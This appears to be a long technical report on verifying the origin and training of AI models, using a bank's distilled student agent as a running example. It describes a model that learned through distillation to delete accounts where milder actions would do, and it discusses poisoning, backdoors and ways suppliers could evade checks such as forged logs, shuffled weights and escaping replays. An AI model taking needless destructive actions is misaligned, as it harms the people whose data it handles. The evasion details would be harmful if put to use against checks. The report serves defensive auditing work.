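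Attestations usually follow the format of in-toto, a framework for documenting how people make software. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which gives the name and digest of a file, and a predicate, which contains the claim about that file. The signature covers both, so a supplier cannot attach one model's good test report to another model.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specifies what a claim about a build should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the digests of all dependencies. SLSA also grades how well a producer protects the build. At the higher levels, the build service itself writes and signs the record, so an employee cannot simply type in a false one. This offers less protection against a dishonest supplier that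 runs its own build service. The current version, 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November, also covers how developers write and review source code.

Distillation does not fit this scheme neatly. A record of the student's training run would list the dataset and its digest as a dependency, but readers cannot tell from the digest who wrote the data. The supplier needs a second attestation for the dataset, which names the teacher, its prompt and the filters. The dataset's digest appears in both attestations and links them. CoSAI recommends building such chains once an organisation has learned to sign individual files. On-policy distillation may involve no teacher-written dataset, in which case the supplier must list the teacher as an input to the training run. If the teacher is a closed model, the supplier cannot compute a digest of its weights and can give only its name, version and dates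 of use.

Bills of materials gather these facts into one inventory that programs can read. The main standards are CycloneDX and SPDX. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026), whose examples use version 1.7, says a model's bill typically documents identifiers, architecture, datasets, prompt templates, hardware, training settings and test results. A bill can also state the model's pedigree. There is no entry for a teacher model, but an organisation can register a name and add custom fields under it.

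OWASP CycloneDX reports that more than 300 tools use the standard. That figure covers all kinds of software, so it does not show how many models have a bill of materials. Version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, is meant to attach an author, evidence and a level of confidence to each claim. The same document could then include both a supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has separate groups of fields for models, datasets and builds. It also describes how items relate to each other, which suits a history involving several models. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) counts 76 relationship types in the draft of version 3.1, up from 59. SPDX (2026) released that draft for testing in January, and its news page showed no final version by September.

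Publishers do not always fill in the available fields. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular collections of compressed models, and only 19 had a model card that stated which release of the conversion software the publisher had used. Some compression methods also use calibration data, statistics that guide the rounding of the weights. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires publishers to record these data as an input to the compressed file.

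### A record for the bank's student

The table below shows what a useful record of the bank's student might contain. The values are invented. In this example, the supplier trained the student on the teacher's written answers.

| Entry | Example | Do existing formats hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's files | Digest of the manifest | Yes, in OMS |
| Base model | Name, version and digest | Yes, as a pedigree in CycloneDX or a dependency in SLSA |
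| Teacher | Name, version, digest and its own base model | Partly: a bill can list the model, but its role as teacher needs a custom field |
| Form of transfer | Written answers only | Needs extending |
| System prompt given to the teacher | Full text | Partly: CycloneDX has prompt templates, but the link to the generated data needs a custom field |
| Generation dates | 3 to 5 March 2026 | Partly: SPDX has start and end times for a build, and the supplier could record data generation as one |
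| Filters | 400 records generated; word patterns removed 31 and tool names 6 | Partly: SPDX describes data processing, but the count for each filter needs a custom field |
| Training data | Digest of the remaining 363 records | Yes |
| Training settings | Adapter size, learning rate, number of passes, random seed | Yes |
| Tests on the student | Chose deletion in 30 of 100 tasks that allowed a milder action | Yes, as test results |
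| Tests on the teacher | Chose deletion in 84 of the same 100 tasks | Partly: the teacher's own bill can hold them, but the student's bill needs a link |

The teacher's system prompt is easy to overlook. In the main owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher prompted to favor owls and the neutral one differed only in their system prompts, so their weights would have had the same digest. A record that identified the teacher only by its weights would have omitted the cause of the owl preference.

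The entries for the two base models help the bank judge whether a trait could have passed through clean data, since this mostly happens between models with the same or closely related starting weights. The tests on the teacher are the entry most likely to reveal the habit of deletion. A general skill score would not have shown this habit in Dang and colleagues' teacher, but it was so strong that a test for it would almost certainly have found it.

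Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a supplier unwilling to reveal its training data publish a commitment, a short number that fixes the list of training items without disclosing them. The supplier can later prove that a particular item is or is not on the list, while keeping the rest secret. In such schemes, the supplier uses a secret key to assign every possible item a position in a tree similar to the one in Sigstore's log. It then proves that it calculated the item's position correctly and shows what is there. If the item is not on the list, the position is empty.

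With such a commitment, the bank could ask whether the supplier had used a record that the teacher's developer had since withdrawn. It would have to ask about the exact text, because a record with one changed word counts as a different item. Proving that a record is absent does not help against subliminal learning, because no single record shows the fault. The commitment also covers only the data the supplier says it used, and the bank would need other methods to confirm that the training run used those data.

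### A gate for incoming models

The bank also needs a procedure for acting on these records. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model, adapter or dataset must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The supplier submits signed in-toto attestations describing the training data, code, settings and software versions. It also submits a CycloneDX bill of materials for the release, covering the file format, any program code inside the package, scan results, basic tests and the permissions the model needs.

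The gate first checks the file format, because some formats allow hidden code to run when a user loads the model. It then verifies any signatures and attestations and scans the package for malicious code. An organisation with monitoring tools can add evidence from a trial run. Finally, the gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines it and lists what the publisher must fix. If the model tries to contact an outside server during a trial run, the gate blocks it.

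Tan and colleagues present a design but have no results yet. They plan to report coverage, the share of simulated attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless files is just as important. Because so few publishers sign their models, a gate that required signatures would probably quarantine most models on a public hub.

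The bank's student could easily pass this gate because its format is safe, its signatures are valid and it contains no malicious code. The basic tests that Tan and colleagues list do not include one for unnecessary deletion, and they acknowledge that scanning files cannot fully detect faults in behaviour. The bank could add a rule that quarantines any student whose record omits the teacher's name or the results of testing the teacher for destructive actions. A program can apply such a rule only if all suppliers use the same field names, which is a good reason to extend the standards instead of letting each supplier invent its own fields.

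### Signed skills for agents

A signature can also cover the skill files that a teacher agent may leave for its student. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when it needs them. NVIDIA signs the whole folder with OMS, as described in *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. The strict check fails if anyone has added a file since signing. An option makes the check ignore added files. The sample command in NVIDIA's announcement uses this option, but the documentation recommends the strict check for production.

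NVIDIA calls these skills "verified", meaning that they have been catalogued, scanned, signed and documented. The scanner checks for dangerous code, hidden instructions and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its contents. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* distinguishes scanning from signing, which lets users confirm that they received the same files that NVIDIA reviewed. The documentation states that signing does not prove a skill safe. When NVIDIA announced the scheme, standard measurements of how well each skill performs its task were not yet available.

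Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, sets a higher standard and treats every skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified its behaviour, no matter who signed it. Each skill has one of four levels:

- **Unverified:** a person must approve every irreversible action that the agent takes while using the skill, such as deleting a file.
- **Declared:** a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a stated list of actions. The agent needs approval only for irreversible actions outside the list.
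- **Tested:** the skill has also passed tests designed to make it misbehave.
- **Formal:** a machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list. Metere described this level as aspirational in May 2026.

The levels are meant to reduce the number of requests for approval, because people who must approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. But the levels only limit which kinds of action an agent may take, and a permitted action can still be unwise. For example, a skill for handling dormant accounts could legitimately list deletion. Once a trusted signer had vouched for the skill, the agent could delete those accounts without asking anyone, even when archiving them would have been enough. The bank would be safer leaving deletion off the list, so that a person still had to approve it. That would also guard against a tendency to delete in the model's own weights, a type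 of fault that Metere's scheme does not otherwise address.

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 11 open-source agent frameworks and found that those that check a skill's origin at all use it to grant trust, not to refuse it.

### Unknown faults, false claims and omissions

An honest record can be useful even if nobody knew of a fault at signing. Once OpenAI published the cause of its models' goblin habit, for example, a company with signed histories could have searched them for every student of the affected models. CoSAI gives a similar example of auditors tracing a biased model back to the data or training step responsible. Like a product recall, this depends on somebody discovering the fault and announcing it.

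Dishonest suppliers are a harder problem. The threat of losing the bank's trust may deter an established company, but an unknown supplier can open a new account under another name. An impostor can also obtain a valid signature for an account that looks like a famous company's, because the certificate shows only who controls the account. The bank should therefore get the expected identity from a separate source, such as its contract with the supplier.

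Involving several signers makes lying harder. The teacher's developer could sign the record of which model produced the data and when, and an independent laboratory could sign the test results. The supplier would then need the relevant signer's help to falsify either part.

Signatures cannot show that a record is complete. Suppose the supplier also trained the student for a day on answers from a second teacher and left this out. Every remaining statement could be true, every digest could match, and each signer could be honest about its own part. To detect the omission from the records, the bank would need evidence that the listed training steps are enough to produce the weights it received.

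## Proving how a model was trained

The bank would not have to trust the supplier's record if it could check that the listed steps produce the delivered weights. The most direct check is to repeat the training. This may be realistic for the bank's student, because fine-tuning a small adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 363 records would probably take less than an hour on one data-centre processor. The bank would need the base model, the records, the settings and the random seed. It would also have to accept small differences between its weights and the supplier's, because processors round differently.

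Repeating a training run to check it is impractical when the run is large or the supplier will not share its data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government checking every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a trainer can produce once and others can check with little computation. Such evidence could reveal an undisclosed second teacher model or an insider's changes to the weights after training, neither of which a valid signature rules out.

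### Logs that a checker can replay

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check training work that its owner had farmed out to other machines. The log contains the weights at regular intervals, the settings, and a list of the data used in each step, with digests of those data. A checker loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps on the listed data and obtains $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

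$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is an allowance for hardware noise. To save effort, the checker repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most. Honest training moves in small steps, whereas a forged log usually has to jump somewhere.

Starting weights that are not random need their own proof of training. Otherwise a thief could take someone else's finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the starting weights happened to be good. This requirement can be hard to meet in distillation, because most student models start from a base model whose developer may not have kept the training log needed for the proof.

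A year later, all of the scheme's inventors co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that nobody can make the check provably robust without a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep learning.

Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data is meant to resist cheating by any trainer with a feasible amount of computing power. This is a harder goal than that of proof-of-learning, which is meant only to make forging a log take at least as much computation as honest training. A supplier with something to hide might willingly do that much computation. In proof-of-training-data, the checker receives all the data, code and saved weights.

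The trainer must derive its random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\Vert\,\cdots\,\Vert\,H(d_n)\,\Vert\,r\big),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the records, $H$ produces a digest and $r$ is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one record would produce a completely different order, so the trainer cannot easily invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the saved weights.

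The checker then looks for signs that the model trained on the listed records. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage as the model's average error on held-out text minus its error on the record. If the trainer used a record between two saved checkpoints, this difference should jump from the first checkpoint to the second. In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, tests for this pattern detected invented checkpoints and data that the trainer claimed to have used but had skipped. Testing 1% of the data took only 1.3% as much computation as the training run.

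Undisclosed data are harder to catch, because the checker does not know which text to test. Repeating the affected segment of training exposes them, and a large addition causes an unusually large change in the weights. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, and that a backdoor could too. This is the most worrying gap for the bank, because a day's training on a second teacher's answers is this kind of addition. The method also does not apply when the data are unknown in advance, as in on-policy distillation, where the student generates its training text as it goes.

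### Proofs that keep the data secret

Proof-of-training-data requires the trainer to show everything to the checker, but a zero-knowledge proof of training does not. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as a way for the trainer to prove that they correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset. The commitments work like the ones described earlier for training data.

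*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main parts of such a proof. The supplier rewrites each training step as a long list of simple equations between whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that all the equations hold. Much of this work is proving that large sums are correct, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol does this in a few short rounds.

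Suppose the supplier claims that the four values of $g(x,y) = x + 2y + 3xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each 0 or 1, add up to 9.

1. The supplier adds $g(x,0)$ and $g(x,1)$ and sends the result, $5x + 2$. The bank puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and checks that they add up to 9.
2. The bank picks a random number for $x$, say 5, which turns $5x + 2$ into 27. The supplier must now show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 27$, and sends $g(5,y) = 17y + 5$. The bank puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 5 and 22, as required.
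3. The bank picks a random $y$, say 3, which turns $17y + 5$ into 56. It then works out $g(5,3)$ for itself and also gets 56.

A supplier who claimed a total of 10 would have to send something other than $5x + 2$ in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the bank's random number would almost certainly fall where they differ. The supplier would then have to defend another false claim, which the bank's own calculation would expose at the end. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the bank checks the last value against the supplier's commitments, and extra masking keeps the underlying numbers hidden.

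Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues list, proves fine-tuning steps for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters when the developer trains only a small adapter. It needs two to four minutes per step on one processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a one-day fine-tuning run would take nearly three years to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and describes combining the steps into a single certificate. According to Xia and colleagues, the paper does not give the model's size, so its figure is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

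Proving a training run that updates all the weights is harder still. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for an older image network. Their own method proves a finished model's test performance instead of its training. The supplier commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test texts, and the supplier proves how well the committed model scored on them. The parts of the proof that they measured took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The bank could use this method to test a model whose weights it may not see, but it would learn nothing about where the model came from.

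In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to verify the largest training runs. They cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of these runs by about 500,000. They also object that these methods prove a version of the training in rounded whole numbers, which differs from what the processors actually compute. In their design, the trainer publishes digests of intermediate results during the run, while the auditor's device records the traffic between machines. The auditor later demands proofs for randomly chosen parts. The researchers have not yet built the system, but estimate that it would add less than 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. The design does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part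 of their network for each token.

If such proofs become easier to produce, auditors could use them to answer more specific questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider proves that training on its committed data produced its committed weights, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. The bank could send its own list of destructive words and learn how many training records contained them without reading any of the records.

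### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) was motivated by a different problem, the large number of machine-learning papers whose results nobody has time to reproduce. During training, an attesting program runs beside the training code on the trainer's own machine, records every step and repeats randomly chosen ones. The bank would receive the resulting certificate and could check it on one ordinary processor core.

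For each training step, the program works as follows.

1. It records a sketch of the weights, which is a short summary explained below. It also records a digest of the optimiser's state (running averages from earlier steps that help determine the next one) and commitments to the batch of data.
2. After the trainer has carried out the step, the program records a sketch of the new weights and a digest of the new optimiser state.
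3. It calculates a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from these records and the previous one. If the number falls below the replay rate, which was 1% in the main tests, the program replays the step. The trainer learns the outcome only after committing to the step.
4. In a replay, the program restores the old weights and optimiser state and runs the declared training procedure on the recorded batch. It compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer produced.
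5. It signs the record, which includes a digest of the previous record, and moves on to a new signing key. Altering an old record would therefore break the chain.

The program also checks that each step starts from the weights and optimiser state the previous step produced, so the trainer cannot add extra training between two records. When the trainer releases a model, the program adds a digest of the complete weights, which ties the certificate to the file the bank receives.

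Comparing every weight at every step would be slow, so the program uses a projection. It multiplies each matrix of weights $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with fewer columns, and records a digest of the product $\theta Q$. Suppose a row of $\theta$ has four weights and $Q$ has one column, with 0.5 in every position. The product is then half the sum of the four weights. Changing one weight changes the product, so a trainer who raises one weight by 0.1 must compensate elsewhere in the row to hide it, for example by lowering another weight by 0.1. Liu and Sharma prove that when $Q$ has $\ell$ random columns, any change to a row that leaves the product the same must alter at least $\ell + 1$ weights. This makes the weight chosen at random in step 4 more likely to expose hidden tampering.

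The program commits to the data in two ways. It computes an ordinary digest of the whole batch and a rolling hash of every run of $L$ consecutive tokens. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, written as numbers, the hash is

$$h = t_1 a^{L-1} + t_2 a^{L-2} + \cdots + t_L \pmod p,$$

with a fixed number $a$ and a large prime $p$. If $L$ is 2 and $a$ is 10, for example, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give the hashes 31 and 14. Anyone who has a passage can calculate its hashes and search the certificate for them. Finding them indicates that the trainer used the passage, and their absence indicates that it did not. Liu and Sharma support queries about absence only when the trainer also discloses its training data, whereas queries about presence work when only the weights are public. Either query covers only the exact wording.

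### The odds of escaping a replay

Suppose the supplier spends 300 steps training on a second teacher's answers while declaring other data. If the program replays each step with probability 1%, and every replay of a false step exposes it, the supplier escapes with probability

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. A patient supplier might abandon each run that went badly and start again, and would succeed after about 20 attempts on average. To prevent this, the verifier registers every attempt and treats an abandoned run as a rejection.

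Replaying 1% of steps is too little for the bank's student, because its training is short. With 363 records, eight records per step and three passes through the data, the run lasts about 136 steps. Even if every step were false, the supplier would escape detection with probability $0.99^{136}$, or about 25%. If only 20 steps were false, the chance would be 82%. Replaying 20% of steps would reduce that 82% to about 1%, and the bank could reasonably ask for a replay of every step in a run this small.

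The assumption that every replay exposes a false step is optimistic. A trainer who knows the projection could try to design changes that leave both the sketch and the optimiser state correct. Only the one randomly chosen weight could then reveal the changes. If they touched 10% of the weights, the chance of catching a false step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 false steps would all escape detection with probability $0.999^{300}$, about 74%. The worst-case guarantee is weaker still, because a hidden change might touch far fewer weights.

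Such changes seem hard for a cheating trainer to find in practice. Liu and Sharma searched for alterations to a 100-million-parameter model that would shift its answers on chosen texts without changing the sketch or the model's normal behaviour. The sketch revealed every altered model they report. They also simulated more ordinary cheating, in which the trainer swapped, added or left out data. With a 1% replay rate, the system caught nearly all cases involving enough data to poison a model, including the additions that Choi and colleagues' memory test cannot reliably detect.

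The tests measured time and memory overhead on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a run with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors, recording and replaying took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory. This overhead is far lower than that of a zero-knowledge proof, although the measurements covered 100 million tokens and not a complete training run. Overhead was lowest when processors spent much of their time exchanging data, because the system could copy weights in the meantime.

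The low overhead depends on trusting the attesting program, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma's strict version would use a cryptographic proof that the program ran as written. Their fast version instead disguises the program's code and assumes that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the certificate. They call this an engineering assumption, and they did not carry out a full professional security audit. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is only weak evidence that the certificate would withstand a supplier who could work on it for months. Another option is to use processors that can attest to the code they run, but as Xia and colleagues note, the bank would then have to trust the processor's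 manufacturer.

The certificate also doesn't cover how the starting weights were produced. A supplier could privately train a base model on a second teacher's answers, present the result as the original base model and start the recorded run from it. If the original is public, the bank can rule this out by comparing the starting weights with the release signed by the base model's developer.

### What a proof would give the bank

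Suppose the supplier of the bank's agent provides a flawless proof of training. The bank then knows that the declared base model, 363 records and settings produced the file on its disk, and that nobody added a second teacher's answers or altered the weights afterwards. The agent would still be just as likely to delete accounts, because it learned to do so from the declared training on records that looked harmless.

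A proof of training would still make other examinations more useful. STIFLE, for example, compares several of the teacher's datasets, so it is of little use if the supplier secretly hands over data other than what it used. The proof would let the bank confirm that it was examining the right base model and, for the dataset used to train the student, the right records.

But the proof starts from a finished dataset, and the dataset's digest does not show which model wrote the data or what system prompt it was given. Akgül and colleagues tie their proof to a manifest of data sources and licences, which could include the teacher's name. The supplier could not change that name later, but the name could have been false from the start. Similarly, a certificate for on-policy distillation could show which scores the student trained on but not who supplied them.

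### Signed answers from the teacher

The teacher's developer could fill this gap by signing each answer together with the prompt, the system prompt, the model version and the date. Because each answer would have its own signature, the supplier could remove bad records without invalidating the rest, although correcting an answer would invalidate its signature. The bank could then require a valid signature on every record in the dataset, which would expose any answers from an undeclared teacher.

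The supplier might be able to prove this without showing the records. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge, a laboratory experiment or the web. They proved, in a standard idealised model, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations. However, one can if the source signs each answer. A teacher that answers a supplier's prompts is a similar outside source. The prover and verifier can be efficient in the theoretical sense, but a proof covering thousands of long answers could still take a lot of computation today.

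A signature from the developer would not show which model was running behind its service. A company could serve a smaller or modified model under the same name, knowingly or by mistake. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for this. The company commits to every intermediate value in the calculation of an answer. The checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input and verifies the arithmetic at each point against the weights of the promised model. In tests that included Llama-2-7B, this cut the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The formal guarantee covers substitutes that behave substantially differently from the promised model, so it might not cover a teacher that differed only in its tendency to delete.

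Chiesa and colleagues assume that the source signs its answers, but the bank can't assume that a commercial teacher does. Before promising such a proof, the supplier would have to ask the teacher's developer whether it issues signatures and what they cover. If the teacher's weights are public, the supplier may not need signatures. It could record the prompts and random seeds, and let a checker regenerate a random sample of the answers. Liu and Sharma's method already lets trainers record the testing of a finished model in much the same way as its training, so recording data generation seems a natural extension.

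With proof of which teacher wrote the records, the bank could ask for that teacher's test results, but the teacher could still be unsafe. A supplier that kept no logs, ran no attesting program and collected no signatures at the time could not produce that proof later without regenerating the data and retraining the student.

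## Inferring a model's origin from the finished model

Even if a supplier kept no logs and collected no signatures, the bank can examine the delivered model for signs of its origin. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned copy stays recognisably close to the original. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, point out that digests, model cards and training logs often fail to identify such copies. An examiner can also study models released years ago this way, regardless of their paperwork.

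Records can also be wrong by accident. Researchers often use a small open model called pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, its developers trained it on a collection of text with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong evidence that the model had learned from the version with duplicates. Their test gave a p-value of $10^{-60}$, which is the probability of a result at least this striking if the model had no connection with the training run being tested.

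A supplier may have started from somebody else's weights, trained on somebody else's outputs, or both. Copied weights are much easier to detect.

### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for copied weights that uses only the models' answers. The examiner sends the same random prompts to the student and its suspected parent, and counts how often their first tokens match. The prompts must have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".

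Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the examiner needs to know how much agreement to expect. For this, the examiner measures how often the student agrees with a set of control models that are clearly not its ancestors. If the student agrees with the suspected parent on a share $\mu$ of $T$ prompts, and with a control model on a share $\mu_c$, a standard test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_c}{\sqrt{2m(1-m)/T}}, \qquad m = \frac{\mu+\mu_c}{2}.$$

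If the bank's student agrees with its declared base model on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 42%, then $z$ is about 5.8, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The suspected parent must pass this test against every control. Because each additional comparison raises the risk of a false positive, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next smallest at most 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on.

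Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. When the task was to pick a model's parent from a list, using 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the true parent–child pairs (its recall). Precision was close to 100% on the easier task of checking a single candidate, as the bank does when the supplier declares a base model. Choosing the most informative prompts cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500.

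Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. Suppose a student agrees with an unrelated model on 44% of prompts and with the closest control on 42%. This difference could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts ($z$ is 0.9), but it is statistically significant with 10,000 ($z$ is 2.9). The extra agreement is then real, but it may come from similar training data rather than descent. The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set, where a coding model, for instance, might have had no other coding model among its controls.

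Other measurements confirm that similar behaviour is an uncertain guide to ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to the next token. Llama 2 was closer by that measure to Amber, which another group trained from scratch, than to CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the supplier isn't trying to fool the test. A supplier who knew about the test could add noise to the student's answers.

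### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar training data by looking for evidence that only one training run could have left. Text seen late in training affects a language model's predictions more than text seen earlier, although the earlier text still has some influence. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows through the later. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model, even one trained on the same documents, should not predict documents from late in that shuffle better than those from early in it.

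The examiner takes a random sample of the parent's training documents, scores how well the student predicts each one, and correlates these scores with the documents' positions in the parent's training run. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable over enough documents. Because the training order was shuffled at random, the p-value is exact, whatever the documents contain. Some documents are easier to predict than others, so subtracting an unrelated model's scores removes much of the noise and cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

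In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text during fine-tuning, and the test failed to detect their origin.

The test requires the order of the parent's training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. They also tried to trace text to a parent model without access to the model that wrote it. The method that used less computation needed several hundred thousand tokens. When they repeated the last part of the parent's training on reshuffled data, a few hundred tokens were enough, though they did this mostly with very small models.

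### Comparing weights

The bank will have the student's weights, and it can download the declared base model's weights if they are public. Zhu and colleagues use the two sets of weights to test whether both models were trained from the same random initialisation. Their method relies on the fact that the hidden units in a layer, which compute its intermediate values, have no natural order. Anyone can swap two units, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. So if two developers start from different random weights, there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in the other.

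For each layer, the examiner pairs every unit in the first model with a unit in the second to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. With five units, a fine-tuned copy would give the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, because each unit still most resembles the unit it was copied from. Two unrelated models would produce that pairing with a probability of 1 in 120. A model the size of Llama 2 has 11,008 units in each of its 32 layers, so a coincidental match is practically impossible.

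Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test classified them as unrelated.

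A dishonest supplier can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, without making the model worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In most current models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers together, and a supplier who moves one of them presumably has to move the other to keep the model working. The examiner pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set of numbers. If the supplier has put five copied units in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, both pairings recover that order, so they agree. If the models are unrelated, the pairings agree only by chance.

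This second test doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be, and on every related pair they were close to zero. It also works on models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a copied model after they retrained any single layer from scratch.

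Thakur and Khoury published a faster method in August 2026. Most language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. One matrix of weights, $W_{\text{in}}$, leads from the input to the hidden units, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, leads back. Their product $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ stays the same however anyone shuffles the hidden units, because the two matrices undo each other's reordering. However, training gives this product a similar pattern along the diagonal in all such models, related or not. Thakur and Khoury remove the pattern by subtracting the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry:

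$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1\\ 2 & -1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The remainder is called a residual signature, although it involves no key and is a natural fingerprint. The lineage score is the average similarity of these remainders across the blocks of two models. It is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In a trial on small language models, the lowest-scoring descendant, which had 70% of its weights removed, scored 0.855, and the highest-scoring unrelated model scored 0.004. Merging an adapter into the weights, as the bank's supplier might have done, left the score above 0.99. Among public models, two descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99 and CodeLlama scored 0.336, while seven unrelated models of similar design scored at most 0.0004.

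Even with those gaps, the number of known unrelated models limits how low the formal error rate can be. The examiner calls two models related if their score exceeds every score for known unrelated models, so with seven unrelated models for comparison, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/8. A supplier can also lower the score deliberately. In a small test network, Thakur and Khoury reduced it to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below the threshold with a 12% loss. A supplier with a strong reason to hide a model's origin might accept either loss.

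### Parents, grandparents and false claims

A supplier may also want to claim an ancestor that its model doesn't have, for example a carefully tested model from a respected company. The lineage score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to tell a parent from a more distant relative. From the weights of the parent $\theta_P$, the child $\theta_C$ and the parent's own starting point $\theta_0$, they construct an artificial third model:

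$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C.$$

A weight that started at 0.2 and reached 0.9 in the parent and 0.7 in the child would be 0.4 in the artificial model, which represents what fine-tuning changed. If the child came from the parent, the child and the artificial model together should account for the parent's behavior. Shang and colleagues ask all three models the same questions, turn the answers into vectors, and use a small network trained on known model families to estimate how well the child's and the artificial model's answers together account for the parent's.

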